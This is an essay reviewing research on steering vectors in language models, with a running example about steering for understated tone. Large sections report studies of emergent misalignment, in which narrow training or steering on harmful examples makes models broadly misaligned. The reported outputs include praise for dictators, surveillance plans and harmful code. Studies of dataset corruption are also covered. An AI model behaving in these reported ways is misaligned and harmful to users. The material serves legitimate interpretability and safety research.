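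Good transfer doesn't show that the vector captured the intended concept. The questions kept their content and two-answer format when the instructions changed, so a vector for some incidental feature of the questions could have transferred just as well. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ both contained that feature, their ratio would be close to 1.

### When the examples agree on a direction

Braun and colleagues tried to find out why some datasets are much easier to steer than others. They used Llama 2 7B Chat, 36 datasets of the same kind, and seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples and the answer already filled in. All seven types worked on average, but they also moved many test questions in the wrong direction, from 29% for the best type to 43% for the worst. The share for individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures include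 any fall in $m_{LD}$, however small, so they overstate how often steering would change the model's answer.

One predictor they found was whether the training examples agree with one another. Each question gives a difference $\Delta_i$ between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector $v$ is the average of these differences. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends the same experiments, defines directional agreement through the cosine of each difference with that average:

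$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

If all the differences point the same way, the agreement is 1. Datasets with higher agreement had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better on datasets whose positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering direction. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well.

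Agreement also affects how many examples it takes to get a stable vector. Braun drew subsets of 15 to 150 pairs from each dataset and compared their vectors with one made from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Datasets that were easier to steer reached these levels with fewer pairs. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, which raises the similarities a little.

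To use agreement as a check on the boat notes, she would first have to pair each note with one of the raves, and Braun points out that the agreement depends on the pairing, although the vector doesn't. High agreement would also show only that the pairs share some direction. It might be any direction in which the exemplars consistently differ from the contrast examples, and a confound can be the most consistent difference.

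The toy example makes this concrete. Let each pair also differ in ways peculiar to itself, and suppose that these add 3 units in a direction unrelated to the others. If $v$ is the vector that unlimited pairs of this kind would give and $v_n$ is the vector from $n$ pairs, then approximately

$$\cos(v_n, v) = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert v \rVert^2 + 3^2/n}}$$

With $n = 1$, this is the agreement of a single pair with the long-run average.

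| Contrast examples | Agreement | Stability with six pairs | Cosine of $v$ with understatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, effusive, other subjects | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| Short, effusive, about boats | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The confounded set looks better on both diagnostics. Length and topic add a large difference that is the same in every pair, so the pairs agree and six of them are enough to give a stable vector. Once she has matched the sets for length and topic, the only consistent difference left is tone. That difference is smaller relative to the noise, so she would need about 74 pairs to get an equally stable vector. Someone who picked the set whose pairs agree more would therefore get a vector that mostly represents short texts about boats.

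This doesn't contradict Braun's finding. The test questions came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so whatever direction the pairs shared, intended or not, probably helped on the test questions too. Agreement can predict that a vector will have a strong and regular effect, but not which effect. Low agreement is more informative because it suggests that the vector may not do anything reliably.

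### Replacing some of the examples

If part of the example set changes, the formula for the difference in means predicts what happens to the vector. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the pairs is replaced by others, whose average difference is $u$. The new vector is

$$v' = (1-p)\,v + p\,u$$

Replacing pairs with gibberish should give a $u$ close to zero, so the vector gets shorter but keeps its direction. Swapping the labels within pairs makes $u = -v$, so the vector becomes $(1-2p)\,v$. With 20% of the labels swapped, the vector keeps 60% of its length, and a larger multiplier can restore the rest. Pairs that illustrate some other behaviour instead turn the vector towards that behaviour.

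Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, tested all three kinds of change on six behaviours, with 800 training pairs each, in three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The results largely matched the algebra. Random strings of characters hardly changed the direction, even when they made up 40% of the pairs. Swapped labels mostly shortened the vector, and did clear damage when more than about 20% of the pairs were swapped. Overall, steering tolerated changes to 10–20% of the data.

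Adding pairs for another behaviour had the strongest effect. When the two behaviours pointed in roughly opposite directions, the added pairs weakened the intended behaviour and usually strengthened the other. When they pointed in similar directions, as coordination with other AIs and power-seeking did, the intended behaviour sometimes improved, but the vector still picked up a bias towards the added one. In some tests on the two larger models, however, the added behaviour did not increase.

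Anderson and colleagues warn that such an addition may go unnoticed because the main behaviour changes so little. By the formula, if $u$ is as long as $v$ and at right angles to it, replacing 20% of the pairs gives a vector whose cosine is 0.97 with the old one and 0.24 with $u$. A test for the intended behaviour would therefore show almost nothing wrong, and only a test for the other behaviour would reveal the component along $u$.

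The boat notes are an extreme version of this case. All the examples have the second property, not just a fifth of them, so there is no clean majority against which it would stand out. This matters for the main safeguard that Anderson and colleagues recommend, a robust average that gives less weight to activations far from the centre. This average recovered much of the steering lost when labels were swapped or examples of an opposed behaviour were added. It was less dependable when the added behaviour was similar to the target, and in one case it moved the vector closer to the added behaviour, apparently because it treated genuine examples as the outliers.

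A method that protects against bad examples by giving unusual ones less weight would have no basis for reducing the weight of boats in the boat notes. If she then added the calm letter, it would probably be the outlier, and the method could discount the example that distinguishes her target from other possible concepts.

### Removing noise from the vector

One can also try to remove noise from the vector without changing the examples. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. The one they used for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features. They kept only the features whose average strength differed most between the positive and negative examples, and computed the vector from those.

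The measure of success was how much steering raised the share of 50 test prompts on which the model showed the intended behaviour. For difference-in-means vectors, the best of four settings beat the ordinary vector by 4 to 10 percentage points on five of six behaviours and did slightly worse on the sixth, refusal. These gains are modest and may be real, but each prompt is worth two points, and picking the best of four settings after seeing the results favours the method. With 5,000 features, the method did worse than the ordinary vector on three of the six behaviours.

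Zhao and colleagues' method targets the formula's chance term, the many small differences that happen to remain after averaging. It selects features by the size of the difference, so it does not remove a large, systematic difference. In the toy example, keeping the two largest components of $(1.6, 4, 4)$ would leave shortness and boats and remove understatement.

Removing a systematic confound requires another source of information. Xenos and colleagues used topic labels to find the topic direction, then subtracted it from the vector made with topic-imbalanced data. They also tested a projection that uses examples labelled by concept, not topic, to estimate which variation is irrelevant and filter it out. Under the same topic imbalance, its steering score was 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got with topic labels, and its vector had a cosine of only 0.071 with the topic direction.

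The experiment covered ten concepts and one kind of confound, so its evidence is encouraging but limited. It also used labelled data for several concepts, which the boat notes lack. If someone wanted more texts about boats, a filter that removed boats would remove the target.

### When some examples are more telling than others

A difference in means gives each example the same weight, whether or not it helps to distinguish the target from its rivals. Vectors trained by optimisation need not weight the examples equally. The same is true of function vectors, which form inside a model as it reads worked examples in its prompt. At the last position in the prompt, certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, combine information about the task from the examples. If a researcher adds the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, the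 model often performs the task anyway.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied function vectors from prompts in which about two thirds of the examples each time were ambiguous. One task was to put English verbs into the past tense. The example "let: let" is ambiguous because it fits both this task and copying the word, while "make: made" fits only the past tense. Another task was to translate English into French, where "menu: menu" is ambiguous in the same way but "soldier: soldat" isn't.

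Wang and colleagues found that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors, one for each example. The average cosine between the actual vector and the best such sum was at least 0.925. So function vectors also add up their examples, but the weights vary. In prompts with ten verbs, three of them unambiguous, those three received 61% of the attention that the relevant heads paid to the examples. When the researchers blocked the flow of information between examples, the share was 32%, close to the 30% expected if every example received equal attention. The model evidently compares the examples and gives more weight to those that make the task clear.

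To test whether this shift in attention matters, the researchers combined parts of the blocked and unblocked runs. Some combinations took only the distribution of attention from the unblocked run, and others took only the information that each example contributed. Using the distribution of attention improved the function vector more consistently than using the information. This is good evidence that the shift in attention contributes to better performance.

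The tasks all had short, definite answers, and most of the reported results come from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, so it is unclear whether something similar happens with a tone of voice. If it does, a model that read the calm letter together with the six notes might give the letter more than the one-seventh weight it has in a plain average. But every prompt in the study contained some unambiguous examples. Without the letter, the boat notes include none, so there is no clearer example for attention to shift to.

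## Does a trained steering vector learn the narrow concept or a broader one?

A difference in means includes whatever separates the exemplars from the contrast examples, so nothing in the method chooses between concepts that fit. A researcher can also get a steering vector by training it. She collects prompts $x_i$ with responses $y_i$ that show the target, leaves the model's weights alone, and adjusts the vector $v$ in small steps to make those responses more probable. The quantity she minimises is the loss:

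$$L(v) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_v(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $p_v(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the steered model assigns to response $y_i$. Two concepts that fit every example can still differ in loss, or in how long the vector has to be to reach a given loss. The training objective therefore helps determine which concept the vector learns.

To train a vector on the boat notes, the woman would pair each note with a request, such as "How was the weekend on the boat?" The vector might make the model give understated answers to every request or only to requests about boats, because all six notes fit both behaviors.

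Researchers have studied this choice between a narrow and a broader concept most closely in emergent misalignment, where narrow training data leads to broad misbehaviour. When they fine-tune a model on bad medical advice, adjusting its weights until it gives such advice, the model often starts to behave badly on other subjects too. It may praise dictators or recommend scams. Researchers first saw this in models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Most of the evidence still concerns fine-tuned weights, and only some concerns steering vectors.

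### Bad medical advice

Every example of bad medical advice fits both a narrow concept, "give bad medical advice", and a broader one, "behave badly in general". Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared these two solutions. They trained three additions to a model, which were a single steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter. A LoRA adapter is a small trainable correction to a model's weight matrices, and a higher rank allows a more complicated correction.

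In the team's preliminary account, plain training on 6,000 examples produced a model that gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine.

Adding disambiguating examples, in this case good advice on other subjects, worked poorly. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice to a twelfth of the data removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

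The team had more success with a penalty on changes outside medicine:

$$L_{\text{total}}(v) = L(v) + \lambda\, D(p_0, p_v)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's next-word probabilities have moved from those of the original model $p_0$. The team computed it on questions and answers from other domains, such as finance. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With this penalty, a model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

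So even a single steering vector can represent a narrow solution. This is a little surprising, because steering adds the same list of numbers whether the user asks about vitamins or investments. The later layers must supply the condition "only if the question is medical" by responding differently to the same addition in different contexts.

With a weak penalty, some models showed no general misalignment as trained but became broadly misaligned when the team scaled up the trained parameters. These models had learned the broad direction, but too weakly for it to show. With a stronger penalty, scaling up did not cause broad misalignment. A vector that looks narrow at one multiplier may therefore have broad effects at a larger one.

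### Efficiency, stability and the return to the broad solution

The team then investigated why plain training ends up at the broad solution. To test efficiency, they multiplied the trained parameters by a range of factors and measured the loss on the medical examples each time. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm (overall length) to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the broad solutions.

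The difference in norm is more informative than the higher loss, which is not strong evidence by itself. Training with a penalty gives up some fit to the examples to reduce the penalty, so a penalised solution should have a somewhat higher loss than the best unpenalised one.

For stability, they added noise to the trained parameters:

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\; x + \varepsilon\, y$$

Here $x$ is the trained vector or adapter matrix and $y$ is noise at right angles to it. If $y$ is as long as $x$, the perturbation changes the direction of $x$ but not its length. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.8. At every noise level, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the broad one. Slightly wrong versions of the broad solution still fit the examples fairly well, which probably makes that solution easier to find in training.

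In a third test, the team trained a narrow solution, then removed the penalty and continued training. Both the steering vector and the adapters returned to the broad solution, so the narrow one was not stable under ordinary training. When the team instead added the penalty to a broad solution, training eventually produced the narrow one, so the result depended more on the objective than on the starting point.

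*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task. It found no strong runs that combined better behaviour outside that task with a similar or lower training loss. This supports the same conclusion for fine-tuned weights, but other schedules might still reach a narrow solution.

It is still unclear why general bad behaviour fits medical examples better than bad medical advice does. One possible explanation is that the loss is logarithmic, so it penalises a few very improbable responses more than many mildly improbable ones. Suppose that each bad answer depends on one word. The broad vector always gives that word a probability of 0.6, while the narrow vector gives it 0.8, except when the model fails to treat the question as medical and the probability drops to 0.001.

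| Vector | Share of questions missed | Average probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | none | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Narrow | 10% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Narrow | 1% | 0.79 | 0.29 |

When the narrow vector misses 10% of questions, it has a higher average probability than the broad vector but also a higher loss. If it misses fewer than about 4%, its loss is lower than the broad vector's. Language models are good at recognising medical questions, so this explanation works only if the narrow vector misses more of them than one would expect.

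A simpler explanation is that the original training had already given the model a strong general concept of bad behaviour, so using that concept takes less change than learning to apply it only under a certain condition. Soligo and colleagues report that the broad direction also affects the model's behaviour on its pre-training text more than the narrow one does, which fits this explanation. The explanation does not cover why models develop such a concept.

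If the same held for tone, it would partly help the woman. A vector that makes every reply understated doesn't have to detect whether a question is about boats, so training might well produce it rather than one that works only on boating questions. But a vector for "write short texts" doesn't have to detect boats either, and it would also make her six notes more probable, so training could produce that one instead. A bias towards unconditional behaviour can remove a condition such as "only about boats", but it doesn't determine which of two unconditional behaviours the vector learns when both fit the notes.

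### Vectors trained on one example

Researchers have trained steering vectors on a single example. In *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, Dunefsky gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct the beginning of a web server program and trained four vectors, each to make a different harmful continuation more probable. One continuation deleted every file on the server, and another let visitors run any command on it.

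Dunefsky then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code while a harmful-code vector was active. An auxiliary vector was also active, but it caused much less misalignment by itself. All four harmful-code vectors made harmful answers more likely. When the model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, 27 of 100 answers contained the string "surveil" with one of the vectors, and none did without steering. With another vector, 17 of 100 answers about whom to invite to a dinner party mentioned Hitler. Most answers were still acceptable, and steering also made incoherent answers more common.

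Training aimed for a fixed probability of the harmful code rather than the highest possible one. Dunefsky thinks this may have helped keep the vector from memorising the snippet. The steering vector also has only 5,120 numbers in this model, and it adds the same ones at every token, so it has little room to store one particular program.

Fine-tuned weights can respond to tiny datasets in the opposite way. In Soligo's experiments, training repeatedly without any penalty on about 4 examples with the rank-1 adapter, or 15 to 25 with the rank-32 adapter, sometimes produced a narrowly misaligned model. These models gave bad medical advice far less often than the ones trained with the penalty, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. With such adapters, training on few examples may let the model learn something specific to those examples. But the two sets of experiments used different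 data and objectives, so they don't isolate the effect of training a vector instead of weights.

If the four harmful-code vectors all represented the same broad concept, we would expect them to be similar. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.217 to 0.374, far above the roughly 0.01 expected between random directions in a space of this size, but far from 1. Dunefsky also trained a vector to make the model answer "Killing all humans" when asked for a fun way to pass the time. Its cosine similarities with the other four were only about 0.08 to 0.11. Evidently, several quite different directions can produce bad behaviour, and training on one example may produce any of them.

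The strength of steering also mattered, as the same vector steered towards the broad concept at low multipliers and the narrow one at high multipliers. Dunefsky applied the vector for remote access to the server at increasing multipliers and counted words in the answers to the question about ruling the world. At low multipliers, the misaligned answers were mostly about general themes such as suppressing dissent. At high multipliers, they were mostly about hacking, or consisted of code.

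Dunefsky suggests that at low strength the model uses only the part of the vector that makes sense in the conversation, which is general badness, while at high strength the vector overrides the conversation. Dunefsky calls this explanation extremely speculative. The pattern comes from one vector and one question, so it may not be typical. For bad medical advice, increasing the strength had instead revealed the broad concept.

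Results from a single example also depend a lot on the example. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, some vectors worked across many new inputs, while others trained the same way on different examples generalized much less. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which covers several model families and sizes, also describes a vector that comes from a narrow task but causes broad misalignment. The effect's severity and stability varied substantially. The evidence that steering vectors can learn the broad concept is therefore reasonably good, but it does not establish how often they do.

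### Vectors for one kind of misalignment

Some directions also fall between the narrow concept and the broad one. Soligo's team took a broadly misaligned model and sorted its bad answers by topic. They computed difference-in-means vectors for misalignment about gender, medicine and money, and added these to the original model. With the gender vector, all the misaligned answers were sexist.

This doesn't mean that the model has a separate direction for sexism. The topic vectors had cosines of 0.65 to 0.95 with the general misalignment vector, so each could be a mixture of general misalignment and its topic. If the two parts are at right angles, the topic part is about 1.2 times as long as the general part at a cosine of 0.65, and about a third as long at 0.95.

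This mixture differs from the narrow solution that the KL penalty produced. The gender vector may push the model to bring up gender offensively whatever the question, while the narrow medical vector doesn't change its answers on other subjects. In the woman's case, one vector might make the assistant write understated texts about boats whatever the request, and another might do so only when someone asks about boats. Either could count as the narrow concept, but only the first would turn her letter to the landlord into a text about boats.

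### Removing a concept during training

The KL penalty requires texts from outside the training domain. Concept ablation fine-tuning is meant to prevent the wrong generalisation without such texts. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes the method, which changes the model's weights rather than training a steering vector.

The researchers first look for directions in the model's activations that correspond to concepts they don't want training to use. They find candidates by analysing how ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations, or with a sparse autoencoder. They then read the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and decide whether to exclude it. If $u$ is an unwanted direction of length 1, they replace each activation $h$ during training with

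$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

which removes the part of $h$ along $u$. Because that part no longer affects the output, training can't lower the loss by changing it. After training, they run the model normally, with nothing removed.

On the insecure code data, ablating concepts reduced general misalignment 18-fold in a Qwen model and 6-fold in a Mistral model, while both still learned to write insecure code. To check whether these models had just learned less overall, the researchers trained others on fewer examples. At the same level of insecure code, the models with ablated concepts were much less misaligned than those trained on fewer examples.

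Their other experiments resemble the boat notes more closely, because every training example contained a misleading cue. In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, and in training that pronoun always matched the gender stereotype for the profession mentioned. The researchers then tested the model on sentences where the stereotype suggested the wrong pronoun. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model generalised wrongly on this task and on most versions of another. Removing directions for the misleading concepts during training raised accuracy in some cases from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

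An accuracy near 0% means the model learned the stereotype almost perfectly. So when two concepts always occur together in the training examples, a model can thoroughly learn the wrong one.

The method does not specify what the model should learn instead. If the woman excluded boats, the model could still learn shortness. She also has to recognise the unwanted concept and find its direction. The researchers failed to do this for a task that paired questions about verb agreement with questions about pronouns, because they found the two grammatical concepts difficult to isolate.

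It is also unclear why the method works. It may work by blocking learning along the direction. But setting a component to zero can itself push the model in some direction, since zero isn't necessarily its neutral value. If that push is towards misalignment, the model may already behave badly enough during training that it doesn't have to learn to. The researchers tested the two effects separately. In one of their two models, changing the activations alone did almost as well as the full method. In the other, it had no effect, and blocking learning along the direction recovered most of the benefit. The explanation may therefore differ between models.

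### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Whether training finds a narrow or a broad concept is partly a matter of degree, and the degree may be predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. They call such a behaviour a persona. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the length of training and other settings, and found an approximate relation:

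$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\, \Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

Here $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the rates of the behaviour in the training domain and in another domain. The probit function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 16% becomes about $-1$, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The intercept $\alpha$ and the slope $\beta$ depend on the two domains. For example, if $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, a rate of 50% in the training domain corresponds to 31% in the other domain, and a rate of 84% corresponds to 54%.

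For all 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis, one line fitted the results from the five models with an $R^2$ of at least 0.9. When the line was fitted on four models and used to predict the fifth, a harder test, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. These predictions are good enough to be useful, but those for unsafe answers can be far off. Between extreme sports and medicine, for example, the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

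Most training choices only moved a model along its line. Shorter training or a lower learning rate reduced spread mainly by making the model learn less in the training domain too. LoRA and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, hardly changed the slope. Updating only the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe answers, by a median of 0.28 for Qwen2.5-14B compared with updating all layers. It made little difference for sycophancy, which appeared in new domains about as often as in the training domain.

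Mukherjee and colleagues also tested in one model whether the choice of layer had the same effect on steering vectors. They computed these vectors as differences in means between a misaligned model's unsafe and safe answers to the same medical questions, rather than training them. Steering at middle layers produced the most unsafe answers, but the slope was noisy and showed no consistent trend with depth. The finding about late layers therefore applies to fine-tuned weights, and there is no good reason yet to expect a late-layer steering vector to be narrower.

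Soligo's penalty kept the behaviour in medicine and removed it elsewhere, which adjusting learning rates and weight decay could not do, probably because the penalty used information about behaviour in other domains. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, found something similar for system messages. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to mention goblins when its system message was "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 56% of answers under that message and in 39.4% under others. When they also penalised changes in how the model behaved with no system message, the rates were 61% and 4.5%.

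The penalty covered only one alternative context, but it also reduced the behaviour under many system messages it didn't include, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a narrow behaviour. The researchers still had to decide for themselves that the behaviour should stay in its context.

### How broad is the broad concept?

Critics of this research argue that the broad concept is less stable, or less broad, than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made the model broadly misaligned. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back.

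The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues rewrote them to a similar length, they could misalign the model again after realigning it. The length difference explains why realignment had seemed fast and lasting, but it doesn't explain the earlier misalignment, as the researchers note. The result also doesn't bear directly on Soligo's comparison of narrow and broad solutions, which used a different procedure. But it shows that an incidental difference in length can affect trained weights enough to change a conclusion, just as it can dominate a difference in means.

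Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) pose a broader challenge in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They compared the activations that test prompts and training prompts produced in the original model. The further a test prompt was from the average training prompt, the less misaligned the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of $-0.73$ across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure is for groups of up to 20 prompts at the best layer for each combination, so the prediction for a single prompt is probably weaker. In the advice datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation there.

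The format of the training data also affected misalignment. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Advice led to more misalignment than code, and changing the format lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

Li's team also questioned whether different datasets lead to the same broad concept. Soligo's team had found very similar misalignment directions in models trained on different datasets. In an OLMo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged $-0.04$. When Li's team removed the medical-advice direction from the activations of the model trained on medical advice, its misalignment rate fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

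These results are hard to reconcile with a single concept of bad behaviour that every narrow dataset activates. They fit better with several concepts of intermediate breadth, such as "give harmful answers to people who ask for advice", which is much broader than bad medical advice but still depends on the form of the examples. The experiments concern fine-tuned weights and directions taken from fine-tuned models, so they don't show how broadly a vector trained directly on the examples would generalise.

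Part of the disagreement is about what "broad" means. In a comment on the team's work, Soligo said that whether emergent misalignment exists is a matter of definition, and explained that the team divides domains by subject. Misalignment that spreads from medicine to other subjects is then broad, even if all the questions have a similar form. By that standard, a vector trained on the boat notes would count as broad if it made the message to the landlord understated, even if it had no effect on a speech or a long report.

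## Can the concept be read off the vector itself?

The woman could try to inspect her steering vector directly instead of judging it by the assistant's replies. She has every number in it and wants to know whether they stand for "understated", "short" or "about boats".

Two ambiguities make it difficult to read the concept off the vector. Many concepts fit the same examples, so the vector may contain the wrong one. Many vectors can also produce the same behaviour, so two vectors that both make replies shorter may look nothing alike. Braun found, for example, that different types of training prompt gave vectors with distinct directions but similar effects. Labelling more texts would reduce the first ambiguity but not the second.

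### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for the second ambiguity. Let $o(x, v)$ be the logits for the next token when the model reads input $x$ and a program adds $\alpha v$ to the activation at one layer. For a small push, the logits change roughly in proportion to it:

$$o(x, v) \approx o(x, 0) + \alpha\, J(x)\, v$$

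$J(x)$ is the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one token's logit changes with one of those numbers.

Now suppose that some nonzero vector $v_0$ has no effect on any logit, so that $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$. The set of all vectors with this property is the null space of $J(x)$. Adding $v_0$ to the steering vector gives

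$$J(x)(v + v_0) = J(x)\,v + J(x)\,v_0 = J(x)\,v$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same first-order effect on the output at $x$. The same holds for $v + \beta v_0$ with any number $\beta$. Infinitely many vectors, in many different directions, therefore have the same effect, and nobody could tell from the logits which one the program had added.

The algebra is right, but its importance depends on the size of the null space. A typical Jacobian has about 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns, so it may have no null space beyond the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice most directions have very little effect. If so, the equivalence is only approximate, and a large enough $\beta$ would make the difference visible. The linear formula also becomes less accurate as $\alpha$ grows, and steering often needs a fairly large $\alpha$.

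They estimate that the null space takes up 86–94% of the activation space. But they derive this from the covariance of the activations, which shows the directions in which activations vary from prompt to prompt. Later layers might still respond strongly to a change in a direction along which activations hardly vary. An earlier version of the paper put the share at 20–25%, so the true size is unknown.

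### Did the vectors do anything?

To test the argument, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct towards five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts, and they used trained classifiers to score the outputs. They then added to $v$ a random vector of length 1 at right angles to $v$, and compared the two versions on 100 new prompts.

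They used Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and counted any absolute value below 0.2 as equivalent. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In a larger test with 50 random vectors for each trait and model, seven of the ten averages were below 0.2 and the other three were between 0.24 and 0.29.

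They also compared $v$ with the first principal component of the activations from the same pairs, the direction along which those activations vary most. Their cosines ranged from $-0.54$ to $+0.32$, but $|d|$ never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of $-0.54$, and $d$ was only 0.19.

These results mean little unless $v$ itself changed the scores. If it didn't, they show only that ineffective vectors score alike. The paper gives scores for the unsteered models only as points on a graph, and it doesn't give the length of $v$. If $v$ is 10 units long, adding one unit at right angles produces a vector with a cosine of 0.995 with $v$, so we wouldn't expect the outputs to differ. If $v$ is only one unit long, the cosine falls to 0.71, which is a substantial change of direction, but steering with a vector that short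 might not noticeably affect the outputs.

Some evidence suggests that the effects were small. The earlier version of the paper, which scored three traits with word-based rules, also lists results for the random vector alone. These range from 95.6% to 101.5% and appear to be trait scores as a percentage of the score with $v$. If so, a random direction did about as well as the steering vector.

The comparison with principal components also suggests that the vectors had little effect. A principal component has no natural sign, since the method finds a line but not which end of it is, say, more polite. Three of the ten components had negative cosines with $v$, so the researchers apparently didn't flip them to match. If the vectors had strong effects, some components should have pushed the trait the wrong way and produced a large $d$, but none did. In the sentiment case, it seems more likely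 that neither vector did much than that both had strong, matching effects. Assuming vectors of equal length and a linear effect, the part of the component at right angles to $v$ would need to raise sentiment 1.8 times as effectively as $v$ does to cancel the part that points backwards and still match $v$.

The earlier version also reports a test in which size isn't a problem, because the added vector is as long as $v$. The test divides the change in the logits from adding this vector by the distance between the logits under $v$ and the logits under a random vector of the same length. The ratio would be 0 if the added vector lay in the null space. The ratios were between 0.49 and 0.90, and Venkatesh and Kurapath take values below 1 as evidence of equivalence. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost at right angles to $v$, so the distance between the two is about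 $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of either. A model that responded equally to every direction, and so had no null space, would therefore give a ratio of about $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and the six ratios in the paper average 0.70.

Braun's result is better evidence that different vectors can do the same thing, because every prompt type produced vectors that worked on average. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) suggests how this might happen. For refusal, vectors from different extraction methods worked through similar circuits in the later layers, and about 10% of the model's connections were enough to reproduce steering's effect. If that holds for other concepts, vectors could differ at the layer where they are added and still lead to much the same computation afterwards.

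### When a hidden difference shows

The two ambiguities are connected because $J$ depends on the input. A vector $v_0$ may have no effect on the tested inputs but a large effect on others.

Suppose, as another toy case, that an activation has just two numbers, one for understatement and one for boats. The output also has two, for how understated the reply is and how much of it concerns boats. When the request is about boats, the reply will be about boats anyway, so a push along the second number changes nothing. When the request is for a letter to the landlord, it does:

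$$J_{\text{boats}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{landlord}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vectors $v = (2, 0)$ and $v' = (2, 3)$ both change the output by $(2, 0)$ on every boating request. On the request for a letter, $v$ changes it by $(2, 0)$ and $v'$ by $(2, 3)$, so $v'$ produces an understated letter with boats in it. The difference between the two vectors, $(0, 3)$, is in the null space only for the boating requests. The concepts "understated" and "understated and about boats" both fit all six notes, and here they correspond to $v$ and $v'$, which have the same effect on any request like the ones the notes would answer.

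With several test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the differences that remain hidden are those in the null space of every one:

$$\ker J(x_1) \,\cap\, \ker J(x_2) \,\cap\, \dots \,\cap\, \ker J(x_N)$$

Another test input can shrink this set or leave it unchanged. A thousand more boating requests would not change the toy set, but one request about the boiler would reduce it to zero.

Venkatesh and Kurapath recognise that varied prompts could in principle narrow the set, but they expect all prompts to leave the same directions hidden, so they conclude that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity. A direction that has no effect on any input does stay hidden whatever the prompt. Such directions matter to a researcher who wants to know how the model represents understatement, but the woman can ignore them because her assistant would write the same replies with or without them. She does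 have to worry about directions that are hidden only on the inputs she tried.

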